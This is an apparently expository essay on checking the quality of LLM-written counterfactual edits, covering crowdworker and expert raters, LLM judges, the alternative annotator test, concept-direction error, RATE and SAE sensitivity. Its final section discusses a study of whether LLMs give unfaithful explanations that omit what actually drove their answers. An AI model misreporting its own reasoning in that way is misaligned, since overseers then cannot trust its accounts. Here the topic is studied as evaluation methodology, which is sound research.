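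A rater who reads 50 stilted reviews in a row may start to treat stilted writing as normal, which is another reason to have raters score unedited texts along with the edits.

Neither group could separate the two kinds of story on grammar, and the teachers scored GPT-2's stories slightly higher (4.56 against 4.50). The experts therefore have an advantage only when they are asked about something other than grammar.

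### What each group tends to miss

Crowdworkers often miss problems with content. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding by Clark and colleagues that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content. It also cites work suggesting that crowdworkers can rate some qualities adequately but struggle to rate usefulness and repetition. If the same holds for edits, a crowdworker will probably notice the awkward wording of "The waiter aspect was of negative service quality" but may miss that the pasta has gone cold, because a sentence about cold pasta reads well.

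Some workers barely read the text. Karpinska and colleagues removed the ratings of anyone whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, which eliminated 42% of the ratings on average. Mechanical Turk's timings overstate how long workers spend reading, since they include time when a task is open in another tab. For one worker, the platform reported an average of 360 seconds per story, but the time between submissions averaged 22 seconds.

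Experts make mistakes too. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 of the ratings on which they had disagreed most. Before the discussion, they rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them no longer agreed with her own earlier rating. They settled 80% of the cases after discussion. Some of their disagreements came from gaps in general knowledge. Others came from how to score slang, which one teacher marked down as bad grammar and the other accepted because it suited the prompt.

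The slang example shows that experts can apply the wrong standard. Ordinary readers are the right judges of whether diners would take a review as a complaint about the service, and a language teacher may be stricter than they are. But most ordinary readers can't tell whether a sentence about interest rates has become more hawkish. "Expert" should mean someone who knows how the intended readers would understand the text, and many people meet that definition for restaurant reviews.

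### Screening, training and pay

The usual worker filters on Mechanical Turk did little to improve agreement in the story experiments. Requiring workers to have an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks barely changed agreement on coherence. Also restricting the task to English-speaking countries raised Krippendorff's alpha for coherence from 0.08 to 0.14, but when Karpinska and colleagues repeated the task with the same filters on another day, alpha was −0.03. Approval rates are a weak filter because requesters rarely reject work, which leaves nearly all workers with high rates.

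Control items test raters' work directly and can reveal poor ratings that would otherwise go unnoticed. *COMPASS* (2022), on software that helps novelists, describes an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues that hid one control item among 11 questions about generated stories. Mechanical Turk workers did little better than chance on it. Researchers who get such a result should discard the ratings or change the task.

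Training raters does not always help. According to Synced (2021), a technology news site, Clark and colleagues tried three ways of training crowdworkers to recognise machine-written text, and none improved their performance significantly. Recognising machine-written text is harder to teach than checking an edit, because fluent machine text may have no reliable giveaway, whereas a guide can explain what counts as a label flip and show borderline cases. Treviso and colleagues gave their four PhD students a page of invented examples at different levels of validity and naturalness before they began rating. There was no untrained group, so it's unclear how much the page helped.

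Practice may matter more than instructions. All three teachers reported that they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories before they used the scale consistently, while most workers rated only one or two. For *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues gave each rater 15 edited texts in total, so by the teachers' estimate some raters would have finished around the time they got used to the task, although choosing a topic for a news item probably takes less practice than scoring coherence. It makes sense to start each rater with about 20 practice edits and leave those answers out of the results.

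Experts don't always cost much more than crowdworkers. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site. The Upwork teachers reproduced the main findings. The higher-paid raters were different people, so these figures don't show whether paying the same crowdworkers more would have made them more careful. Rare expertise, such as a central banker's, would cost far more than a teacher's.

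### People as editors, and authors who rate their own edits

Researchers also disagree about which people should write edits. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited examples from ten datasets so that the correct answer would usually change. They recommend that experts, specifically a dataset's own authors, write such edits because they know which phenomena the dataset should test. They argue that crowdworkers would find those ideas hard to pick up. Most edits took one to three minutes, but edits to the grammatical structure of sentences took 15.

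*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) instructed crowdworkers to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. These instructions correspond closely to label flip, naturalness and minimality. Of the 713 workers who took part, 518 (73%) had edits in the final data.

Neither paper had experts and crowdworkers edit the same texts and then had people judge the edits, so the advice to use experts is based only on argument. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues does not support this advice for film reviews, where crowdworkers did about as well as experts on edit size and prediction flips.

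People shouldn't rate edits they wrote themselves. A writer who meant "Our waiter took his time" as a complaint will read it as one, but a stranger may take it as praise for an unhurried meal. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each author only on edits that someone else had written. On at least 100 film reviews and their edited versions, they gave the expected label to 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edits. On questions about who or what a passage refers to, they scored 95.2 on the originals and 88.4 on the edits. If the writers had rated their own edits, they would probably have scored near 100 on both tasks.

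Because the edits were swapped, the testers lacked the writer's private knowledge of each edit, but they were still co-authors who shared the research team's hopes for the results. Like the authors who rated the sexism edits, they knew how the labels were supposed to change.

A researcher who prompts an LLM to write the edits may be biased when she rates them, because she knows what each edit was supposed to do and a high failure rate would mean weeks of extra work. If her paper argues that LLMs edit badly, she may instead be biased towards failing them. She can still rate the edits herself if nobody else knows the subject, but she should rate them blind, mix in unedited texts and have an outsider rate some of the same ones.

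A newer risk is that crowdworkers may paste the task into a chatbot. The story experiments predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how common this is. If it happens, the researcher is unknowingly using an LLM as a judge, and the usual checks may make the ratings look more reliable. Two workers who use the same chatbot will often give the same answer, which raises kappa, and the time spent copying text back and forth may get them past a minimum-time filter. Control items that people get right and chatbots get wrong would help, and the researcher can find some by running an LLM on edits that trusted raters have already judged.

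### LLM judges and the pairs that people reject

Tang and Qu's study of sentence pairs shows most clearly what an LLM judge can miss. One sentence in each pair is meant to be the acceptable one, and a language model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Tang and Qu called a pair unsupported if at most half of its human judges chose the intended sentence. Of 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, 19 were unsupported.

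Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked the pairs in three ways. In forced choice, they picked the more natural sentence, as the people had. In rating, they scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair failed if the intended sentence did not score higher. Tang and Qu later added a third format, in which the models received the intended answer and judged whether most native speakers would agree with it. The table compares the models with people, and the standard is the majority of the judges who were not on the panel.

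| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Unsupported pairs caught | Flagged pairs that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| LLMs, forced choice | 94 to 95% | 9 to 20% | 21 to 36% |
| Three LLMs voting | 95% | 11% | 29% |
| LLMs, rating | 81 to 90% | 38 to 52% | 9 to 19% |
| LLMs, shown the intended answer | 84 to 92% | 28 to 40% | 10 to 19% |

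The forced-choice LLMs caught two to four of the 19 pairs in which people did not support the intended answer, while one person caught about nine. A vote among three LLMs from different companies did not help, which suggests that they overlooked many of the same pairs. The LLMs scored higher than three people on agreement, but a judge that approved every pair would have scored about as high, because people supported the intended answer in about 95% of them.

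Rating caught more of the unsupported pairs but also rejected many good ones. The LLMs caught more unsupported pairs when shown the intended answer than with forced choice, even though this kind of question tends to make raters more likely to say yes. This may be because they were asked what most speakers would think, rather than what they themselves preferred. Tang and Qu write that this format never beat a single person on F1, a score that combines the last two columns, but in their results it is slightly ahead in one case in each language (0.244 against 0.239 in English), though the differences are trivial.

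Tang and Qu's main test was inconclusive because there were so few unsupported English pairs. They had preregistered the test before collecting any LLM answers. The best LLM had to score below a panel of three people by a margin that chance could not easily explain. Its F1 was 0.077 lower, but the 95% interval ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher, so they recorded what their rules called a "weak pass". The contrast was also much smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where forced-choice LLMs caught 38 to 46% of the 112 unsupported pairs and one person caught 50%.

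### Errors that judges share with the models under study

The second part of the study has stronger evidence. Tang and Qu took the pairs that people supported and asked whether those an LLM wrongly flagged were harder for other language models. They used Gemini's ratings as their main filter, because these had the best F1 on the English pairs, and tested ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on flagged pairs than on the others (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Most of this evidence comes from French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs. The gap for English alone was 15.7 points, with a wide interval of 2.7 to 28.9. All ten models also showed gaps with the other two LLMs as filters and with the forced-choice format.

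In one French pair, the intended sentence calls a painter's oils and watercolours "matériaux" and the other calls them "médiums". Eleven of the 12 native speakers chose "matériaux". Every LLM judge flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models preferred the intended sentence. Deleting such a pair from the benchmark would remove a case where the models differ from people.

Some of the gap exists because difficult pairs are difficult for everyone. Pairs that a single person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs that a majority of a three-person panel flagged were 21.7 points harder. The main filter's gap was clearly larger than the single person's but about the same as the panel's. The forced-choice judges give better evidence of errors that LLMs share, because their gaps were 5.8 to 10.5 points larger than the panel's, although one of the four differences could be due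 to chance.

This explains why the models' scores rose by 5.6 points when Tang and Qu removed the flagged pairs. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of them unsupported, and missed 27 unsupported ones. The models scored 3.4 points higher on this version than on one that people had filtered. In English, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the models' average score was the same on both versions. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, as at most two of the 45 pairs of models changed order. An LLM filter may therefore do little harm to a study that only ranks models, but more to one that reports how well they perform.

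Tang and Qu then repeated the analysis on 756 Dutch pairs, having fixed the filter, models and criteria in advance. Flagged pairs that people supported were 13.4 points harder (interval 5.4 to 21.1), and removing all flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing random ones. The evidence that LLMs differ from people was weaker here. Pairs that one person flagged were also harder, by 8.5 points, and only one of the seven LLM judges had a clearly larger gap. The LLM and human filters gave the same average scores. The human data differed too, because Dutch speakers had rated sentences one at a time.

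### What carries over to counterfactual edits

These are grammatical pairs that no LLM edited, but the point about agreement also applies to LLM edits because it holds for any set of items in which few fail.

Tang and Qu suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that judges and studied models make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar text. This is plausible for edits, but none of these studies tested it. Suppose an edit meant to describe bad service reads "I've had warmer greetings from parking meters." If the judge misses the complaint, which people will recognise, the researcher discards a valid edit that the studied model may well have misread too. Now suppose the edit reads "Our waiter was so rude, he refused to let us leave without a free dessert." Most people will take that as affectionate, but if both the judge and the studied model react to "rude", the researcher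 keeps the edit and counts the model's reaction as sensitivity to bad service. In both cases the filter makes the studied model seem better at recognising bad service than it is.

The size of the problem is probably different for counterfactual edits. It is often clearer whether a review praises the service than which of two words sounds better in Quebec French, so LLM judges may handle the first question well. But GPT-4 accepted far more wrong labels on inference than on film reviews, so a judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Tang and Qu also used short prompts that asked for first impressions, and LLM judges might do better with prompts that give examples or ask for reasoning.

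Wang and colleagues found that choosing a judge from another model family helped when the judge and the editing model would otherwise have been related. But the judge can also share errors with the model under study, and choosing a different developer may not help much there, since Tang and Qu found the same gap in models from seven developers. Agreement among several LLM judges also gives little assurance that they would agree with people. *iFlip* reports agreement among its human raters and, separately, among its LLM judges. Both figures could be high even if the judges and the people disagreed about which edits were good.

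An LLM judge is still useful for deciding what people should read first. Tang and Qu advise researchers to send flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. For edits, people should also read a random sample of those the judge accepted, to find failures it missed.

A sample like that also allows a correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes adjusting a judge's results for its error rates, which the researcher estimates from items that people have labelled. Suppose the judge accepts 98% of good edits and 80% of failed ones, and accepts 95% of the whole set. If $p$ is the true share of good edits, then

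$$0.98p + 0.80(1 - p) = 0.95,$$

so $p$ is about 83%. With a judge this poor at catching failures, the answer is fragile. Had it accepted 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would have dropped to 78%. The correction also gives only the overall rate, so the researcher still doesn't know which edits to remove.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers need to justify replacing human raters with an LLM, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test checks whether the LLM represents a group of raters at least as well as a member of that group does, after allowing for the LLM's lower cost.

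1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the LLM labels it too.
2. The researcher sets one person, $j$, aside. For each item $i$, she works out the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the LLM, $S_i(\text{LLM})$, and the share who gave the same label as $j$, $S_i(j)$.
3. She counts how often each did at least as well as the other. A tie counts for both:

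$$\rho_j^{\text{LLM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[S_i(\text{LLM}) \geq S_i(j)], \qquad \rho_j^{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[S_i(j) \geq S_i(\text{LLM})].$$

4. She tests whether $\rho_j^{\text{LLM}}$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects what the LLM saves. The suggested values are 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
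5. She repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The share of people whom the LLM beats is its winning rate. If that is at least 0.5, the LLM passes.

Passing the test supports using the LLM in place of another rater of the same kind, for the same question and the same kind of text. It doesn't show that the LLM is right, because the test only compares its answers with those of other raters. An LLM that passes on one question may also fail on another. In a dataset of summaries, most of the LLMs passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and factual consistency. An LLM that judges edits therefore needs separate tests for label flip, minimality and naturalness.

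Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one LLM passed with some prompt. On CEBaB, one of the ten, GPT-4o labelled the four aspects of each review. It agreed with the majority 90% of the time and beat nine of the ten crowdworkers. This is good evidence that a 2024 model can label a restaurant review about as well as a crowdworker, but it doesn't show how often the model would detect a failed edit.

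When failures are rare, an LLM judge can pass the test without catching any. Suppose three experts check 100 edits and correctly accept 94 and reject 6. The LLM accepts all 100. It does as well as each expert on the 94 good edits and worse on the 6 bad ones, so $\rho_j^{\text{LLM}}$ is 0.94 and $\rho_j^{\text{person}}$ is 1. The difference of 0.06 is far below the allowance of 0.2 for experts, and the LLM passes with a perfect winning rate. It would also pass with an allowance of 0.15. With an allowance of 0.1, it would fail on 100 edits but pass on 200 in the same proportions.

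Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and one of their results shows it. In their summary dataset, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B came out far ahead of the other LLMs at rating consistency, mainly because it also gave most summaries the top score.

Their remedy is to weight each item by how rare its majority label is, so that the 6 bad edits count as much in total as the 94 good ones. The LLM's score then falls to 0.5 while each expert's stays at 1, so the LLM fails the test. But the result now depends mostly on 6 edits. By their formula for effective sample size, the 100 weighted edits are equivalent to only about 23 unweighted ones, fewer than the 30 they consider necessary for the test. As with kappa, the better remedy is to use a sample with more bad edits.

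*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the test to check an LLM judge. Three graduate students judged whether a model's answers to 120 questions matched the correct ones. The LLM judge passed by beating two of the three, a winning rate of 0.67, and the paper concludes that the judge can be relied on with confidence. The result is weaker evidence if the 120 answers were mostly right or mostly wrong, because the test would then have been easy to pass.

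The standard test also favours majorities, so an LLM that always gives the majority label would do very well on it. Calderon and colleagues point out that, for hate speech, the one rater who objects often belongs to a group that the others don't, and may be the one who has understood the post. They suggest giving such raters or such votes more weight.

One variant, which suits counterfactual edits particularly well, needs only one expert. The researcher tests whether the LLM or a crowdworker comes closer to that expert's labels. The literature lacks a comparison of experts, crowdworkers and LLMs on the same edits, and this test would provide one if the researcher applied the weighting and used a sample with many known failures. The crowdworkers would have to be good, since almost any LLM can outperform someone who spends 13 seconds on each text.

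## How failed edits distort conclusions about internal representations

Failed edits distort some conclusions more than others. An edit that doesn't change its target concept makes the concept's estimated effect too small but doesn't change the angle of the estimated concept direction. However, if many edits make the same unintended change, it can tilt the direction.

### Failed label flips shrink the effect

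Suppose that changing the service from good to bad really lowers a classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.20 on average. A share $e$ of the edits leaves the service as good as it was, and the classifier's output doesn't change on those edits. If $\tau$ is the true mean effect, the researcher measures

$$(1-e)\,\tau + e \cdot 0 = (1-e)\,\tau.$$

With $e$ at 0.15, the 0.20 becomes 0.17. If raters have estimated $e$, the researcher can undo the shrinkage by dividing 0.17 by 0.85.

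That correction assumes that edits fail equally often on all kinds of text. Suppose half the reviews are short, with an effect of 0.10, and half are long, with an effect of 0.30. If all the failures are among the long reviews, where the LLM has more sentences to change, the measured effect is 0.155. Dividing by 0.85 gives 0.18, which is still below the true average of 0.20.

The shrinkage doesn't affect some comparisons. If a researcher runs two models on the same edits, both effects shrink by the same factor under the first formula, so a model that is twice as sensitive to service as the other still looks twice as sensitive. The same is true when comparing a probe's response at two layers of one model.

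Comparisons between concepts are less reliable because each concept has its own edits, which can fail at different rates. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 for service and 0.16 for food, but 30% of the service edits and 5% of the food edits fail. The measured effects are 0.14 and 0.15, so food wrongly appears to matter more.

Gat and colleagues call an explanation method "order-faithful" if it ranks effects in their true order. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, assuming the model's average output on those counterfactuals equals its average output under the true change. Edits that often miss the target don't meet this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover the food and service example.

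### Shared off-target changes turn a concept direction

Now suppose the researcher uses the edits to compute a service direction. Let $v$ be the average change in activations that comes from the service itself, and $b$ the average change that comes from everything else the edits do, such as making reviews longer. If the failed edits share these side effects, the result is

$$\hat{v} = (1-e)\,v + b.$$

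Without $b$, failed flips only make the direction shorter. That doesn't matter to a researcher who cares only where it points. But $b$ can turn it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up, with 1 meaning that they point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. If $b$ is at right angles to $v$ and $r$ times as long,

$$\cos(\hat{v}, v) = \frac{1-e}{\sqrt{(1-e)^2 + r^2}}.$$

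| Length of $b$ relative to $v$ | No failed flips | 15% fail | 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Failed flips distort the direction somewhat when $b$ is present, because they shrink $v$ but not $b$. However, if $b$ is half as long as $v$, eliminating a 15% failure rate raises the similarity only from 0.86 to 0.89, while eliminating $b$ raises it to 1.

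Even a similarity of 0.89 can mislead. If an edit has the typical side effects but leaves the service unchanged, the review's activations still move along $\hat{v}$ a quarter as much as they would if only the service had changed. When 15% of flips fail, this rises to 29%. A researcher who adds $\hat{v}$ to a model's activations to steer its output also adds the side effects.

If $b$ isn't at right angles to $v$, part of $b$ lies along $v$ and makes the service effect look larger or smaller. This could happen if the edits also made the food sound worse and the model represented complaints about food and service partly as general displeasure.

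Using more edits averages out the changes peculiar to single edits, which are a form of sampling error, but it doesn't remove $b$. Suppose these changes are five times as long as $v$ in a typical edit and point in unrelated directions. If $b$ is half as long as $v$ and no flips fail, 100 edits give a similarity of about 0.82 and 10,000 give 0.89, which is the maximum. Splitting the edits into two halves and comparing the resulting directions doesn't reveal the problem, since both halves contain $b$. A second researcher who uses the same editing model and prompt will probably find much the same direction, including the error.

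### Comparing effects from LLM edits and human edits

Comparing LLM edits with human-written ones is one way to measure how much LLM edits distort effects. For the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, Gat and colleagues computed each concept effect twice, once with a person's edit and once with an LLM's edit of the same review, and measured the distance between the results. Each effect is a list of five numbers because the studied models give a probability for every star rating. The table shows the distance averaged over 24 kinds of change, five studied models and three distance measures. A lower number means closer agreement with the human edits.

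| Source of the changed text | One text per review | Ten texts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Small T5 model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best method of finding a similar real review | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random real review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

LLM edits don't give the same effects as human edits, and averaging ten LLM edits of each review narrowed the gap only slightly. If the gap came entirely from random variation between LLM edits, averaging ten would cut the Euclidean distance between the two sets of effects to about a third. When ChatGPT was given examples and DistilBERT was the classifier, the distance fell only from 0.42 to 0.38.

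The distance that remains between the human and LLM edits after averaging the LLM edits could come from off-target changes that ChatGPT makes repeatedly. But each comparison also uses a single human edit, which has its own peculiarities, and averaging more LLM edits can't remove them. Having two people edit the same reviews independently would show how much distance is normal between competent editors.

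The T5 model may also owe some of its low error to having learned the human editors' habits, including their off-target changes.

A concept direction depends on the mean effect, which the average distance doesn't quite measure. If an LLM's edits overstate the effect on half the reviews and understate it on the other half, the average distance could be large even though the mean effect is right. Small errors that always go the same way would give a low distance but a wrong mean. It would help to report the difference between the two mean effects as well.

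Gat and colleagues also built a second benchmark from tweets, in which GPT-4 wrote the reference edits and ChatGPT wrote the edits under test. They point out that the reference edits are model-generated too, which makes agreement harder to interpret. In one reference edit, GPT-4 had to turn the author of a tweet into a farmer. It put her "out in the fields", but it also changed "OMG" to "Gosh" and "my stepmom" to "ma". If ChatGPT gives farmers the same folksy speech, both sets of edits will show a similar effect that comes partly from dialect.

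### Rewriting twice

Researchers can also try to cancel the shared off-target changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, do this for reward models, which score an LLM's answers and which developers use to train it. The method has three steps:

1. An LLM rewrites the text $x$ to change the target concept, which gives $x'$.
2. The LLM rewrites $x'$ to change the concept back, which gives $x''$.
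3. The researcher compares $x''$ with $x'$ and leaves the original out.

Both texts in the comparison have now been through the LLM, so a habit that affects them equally drops out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

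Across the whole dataset, the estimate from single rewrites fell further below zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Double rewrites had a smaller advantage in a second test, which measured how much a review's length affects a sentiment classifier. Single rewrites also gave an effect close to zero in that test, though it drifted as the researchers increased the correlation between length and sentiment in the data.

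The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the off-target properties of a rewritten text don't depend on which way the LLM changed the concept. The second is that these properties add to the score separately from the concept. Write $g$ for the part of the score that comes from the concept and $k'$ and $k''$ for the parts that come from the other properties of $x'$ and $x''$. For a review that started with good service,

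$$\mathbb{E}[f(x'') - f(x')] = g(\text{good}) - g(\text{bad}) + \mathbb{E}[k''] - \mathbb{E}[k'],$$

and under the first assumption the last two terms cancel. An LLM that makes reviews angrier when it makes the service bad, but not calmer when it makes the service good again, could violate this assumption.

The first assumption is also stronger than it may sound, because it requires each rewrite to reset the other properties instead of adding to them. Typos are reset because the first rewrite corrects them, leaving the LLM nothing to correct the second time. Changes in length may accumulate instead. If every rewrite adds 20 words, the first is 20 words longer than the original and the second is 40 words longer, so the two rewrites still differ in length by 20 words. Starting from equal numbers of good and bad reviews would help here, as it does with odd phrasing.

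The second rewrite also doesn't always restore the original meaning. In a sentiment test, one answer described bouillabaisse as a "great example" of a seafood soup, although the dataset labelled the answer as negative. GPT-4o described the soup as "wonderful" in the first rewrite and "disappointing" in the second. The reward score barely changed after the first rewrite, from 0.100 to 0.102, but halved to 0.051 after the second. The double rewrite therefore measured the effect of turning praise into a complaint, even though the original answer contained no complaint. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment is poorly defined for some texts in this dataset and recommend checking for such cases by eye.

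The method makes the shrinkage from failed flips worse, because both rewrites have to work. If the first fails, the service is good in both versions, and if only the second fails, it is bad in both. When each rewrite fails 15% of the time independently, the measured effect is $0.85^2 = 72\%$ of the true one, so a true effect of 0.20 shows up as 0.14, instead of the 0.17 a single rewrite would give.

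The trade can still be worthwhile for a concept direction, where an error in the angle does more harm than an underestimate of the length. Reber and colleagues tested the method only on scores, but a researcher could subtract activations in the same way. The average difference between $x''$ and $x$ would also give an estimate of $b$, since the two should have the same service. Raters would still have to check how often each rewrite changed the concept, and whether the side effects differ between the two directions of rewriting. Reber and colleagues judged their rewrites by reading them and left more formal validation to later work.

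### When a feature fails to activate

Researchers often want to know whether a sparse autoencoder feature activates on every text that contains its concept. A failure to activate is evidence against the feature only if the text contains the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) designed the human check in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* to address this problem. Their texts are newly written, not edited, but the same reasoning applies to edits meant to activate a feature.

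One study defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new ones like them. The score is the share of these new passages on which the feature activates. They didn't give the LLM a description of the feature, because in early experiments adding one made the new texts less likely to activate it.

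The main analysis covers 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that seemed easiest to interpret (those with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9), 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, though 82 is only about 6% of the 1,347.

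If GPT-4.1-mini had written passages that didn't match a feature, the feature would have looked insensitive even if it wasn't. To check for this, human raters judged 102 texts. They compared each text with several passages that activate a feature and rated it as indistinguishable from them, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. They didn't know which of three kinds of text they were rating.

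| Kind of text | Number | Rated indistinguishable | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text that activates the feature (positive control) | 24 | 83% | 96% at least closely related |
| Text generated for a different feature (negative control) | 16 | 0% | All weakly related or unrelated |
| Generated text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% | One unrelated |

Raters gave the top rating to 79% of the generated texts and 83% of the real examples used as positive controls. Much of the 21% of generated texts that missed the top rating may therefore reflect strict raters rather than faulty texts. With only 24 positive controls, the comparison is rough, and the generated texts could still be noticeably worse than the real ones.

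The negative controls show that the raters weren't approving everything. But these controls are easy to spot, because a text written for another, randomly chosen feature is usually about something else. A near miss, such as a passage about cantaloupes for a feature that activates on watermelons, would be a harder test. At least one author also helped with the ratings. The blinding limits how much this could bias the comparison between kinds of text, but the paper gives no figure for agreement between raters.

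All 62 test texts were ones on which the feature had failed to activate. People most need to read these failures because only they can support the claim that a feature misses relevant text. In the widest autoencoders in the study, features activated on about 86% of the generated texts, so raters would have had to read about 440 randomly chosen texts to see 62 failures.

The cost is that nobody checked the generated texts that did activate the feature. Some may have activated it for an unrelated reason, in which case the sensitivity score is too high. To see how much this matters, let $S$ be the measured sensitivity and $d$ the share of non-activating texts that the researcher discards. If all the activating texts are sound, the corrected score is

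$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S}{S + (1-d)(1-S)}.$$

With $S$ at 0.50 and $d$ at 21%, 50 of every 100 texts activate the feature and 39.5 of the other 50 remain after the faulty ones are discarded, so the corrected score is 50/89.5, or 0.56. If 10% of the activating texts were also faulty, the score would be 0.53. If 21% of them were, the two corrections would cancel and the score would be 0.50. The correction also depends on which texts count as faulty, and discarding only those that raters called unrelated (one in 62) hardly changes the score.

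Very low scores stay low after the correction. For example, a sensitivity of 0.20 rises only to 0.24. But the correction is an average over features, and all the faulty texts for one feature could have come from a single bad response by GPT-4.1-mini. Before calling a particular feature insensitive, a researcher should have people read that feature's texts.

Tian and colleagues also found that wider autoencoders have less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The human ratings aren't broken down by width, so we can't rule out that GPT-4.1-mini wrote worse texts for the wider autoencoders, whose features may be more specialised. But discarding 21% of the non-activating texts for the wide autoencoders, and none for the narrow ones, would raise a sensitivity of 0.87 only to 0.89. About 42% of those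 texts would have to be faulty to close even the smallest gap, between 0.87 and 0.92.

The human check covers only features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. The whole study excludes rare features and those that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened their example passages. These restrictions may favour simple features that don't depend on a long context.

Human readers could also miss a fault that affects the model. A feature's activation on a word depends only on that word and the words before it. About 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and features failed to activate more often on these texts. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them Tian and colleagues suspect that the generated texts began too abruptly. A rater might call such a text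 indistinguishable from the real examples because the concept is plainly there. Adding a few opening words to each text and running the model again would test whether abrupt openings caused the failures better than asking more raters would.

### Errors in edits that test a model's explanations

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs explain their answers honestly. They had GPT-4o edit questions by changing or removing one concept at a time, such as a patient's age, and measured how far the studied model's answers shifted. They then compared these effects with how often the model's explanations cited each concept as a reason. An explanation that never mentions an influential concept is unfaithful. Failed edits distort this kind of conclusion, which infers a model's reasoning from its outputs, in the same ways as they distort conclusions about activations.

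The study used 268 edits of 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 314 edits of 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers checked 50 random edits from each set for coherence, completeness (whether the edit changed every mention of the concept) and minimality. They found errors in 6% of the social bias edits and 10% of the medical ones. Only one of the 100 edits was incoherent. The table shows some of the failures.

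| Intended change | What went wrong | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a patient's gender | "Man" disappeared, but "he" and "his" stayed | Gender seems to matter less than it does |
| Swap the races of a Black man and a White woman | Their genders changed places too | An effect of gender counts as an effect of race |
| Remove a patient's vital signs | The body mass index disappeared as well | Vital signs get the credit for both |
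| Remove an ultrasound finding of a mass | The question still asked about "this adnexal mass" | The answer may shift because the question no longer makes sense |

A failed edit, such as one that leaves gendered pronouns in place, can make a model look more honest than it is. If gender influences the studied model but the edit doesn't remove it from the text, the measured effect will be near zero, and an explanation that omits gender will look faithful. Matton and colleagues report that the GPT models were relatively faithful about demographic details in the medical questions, because these details had small effects and the explanations rarely mentioned them. Incomplete edits could account for some of this apparent faithfulness, though probably not much if they are as rare as the check suggests.

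The study measures effects with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because this divergence can't be negative, off-target changes that would cancel out in a mean difference instead produce a small false effect. Suppose a concept has no influence, but careless edits move the probability of one of two answers from 0.5 to 0.6 in half the cases and to 0.4 in the other half. The average change in probability is zero, but the average divergence is about 0.02.

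An edit can also pass all three checks without removing the information. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Deleting the statement that she was "noted to be anorexic" left a coherent question in which she still called herself fat and refused hospital meals. A model could easily infer the eating disorder from those details, so the deletion would understate the disorder's effect. Matton and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem when an edit replaces a value instead of removing it, because the model can then read the new value in the text. Raters could catch such cases by reading only the edited question and trying to guess the value that the edit was meant to remove.

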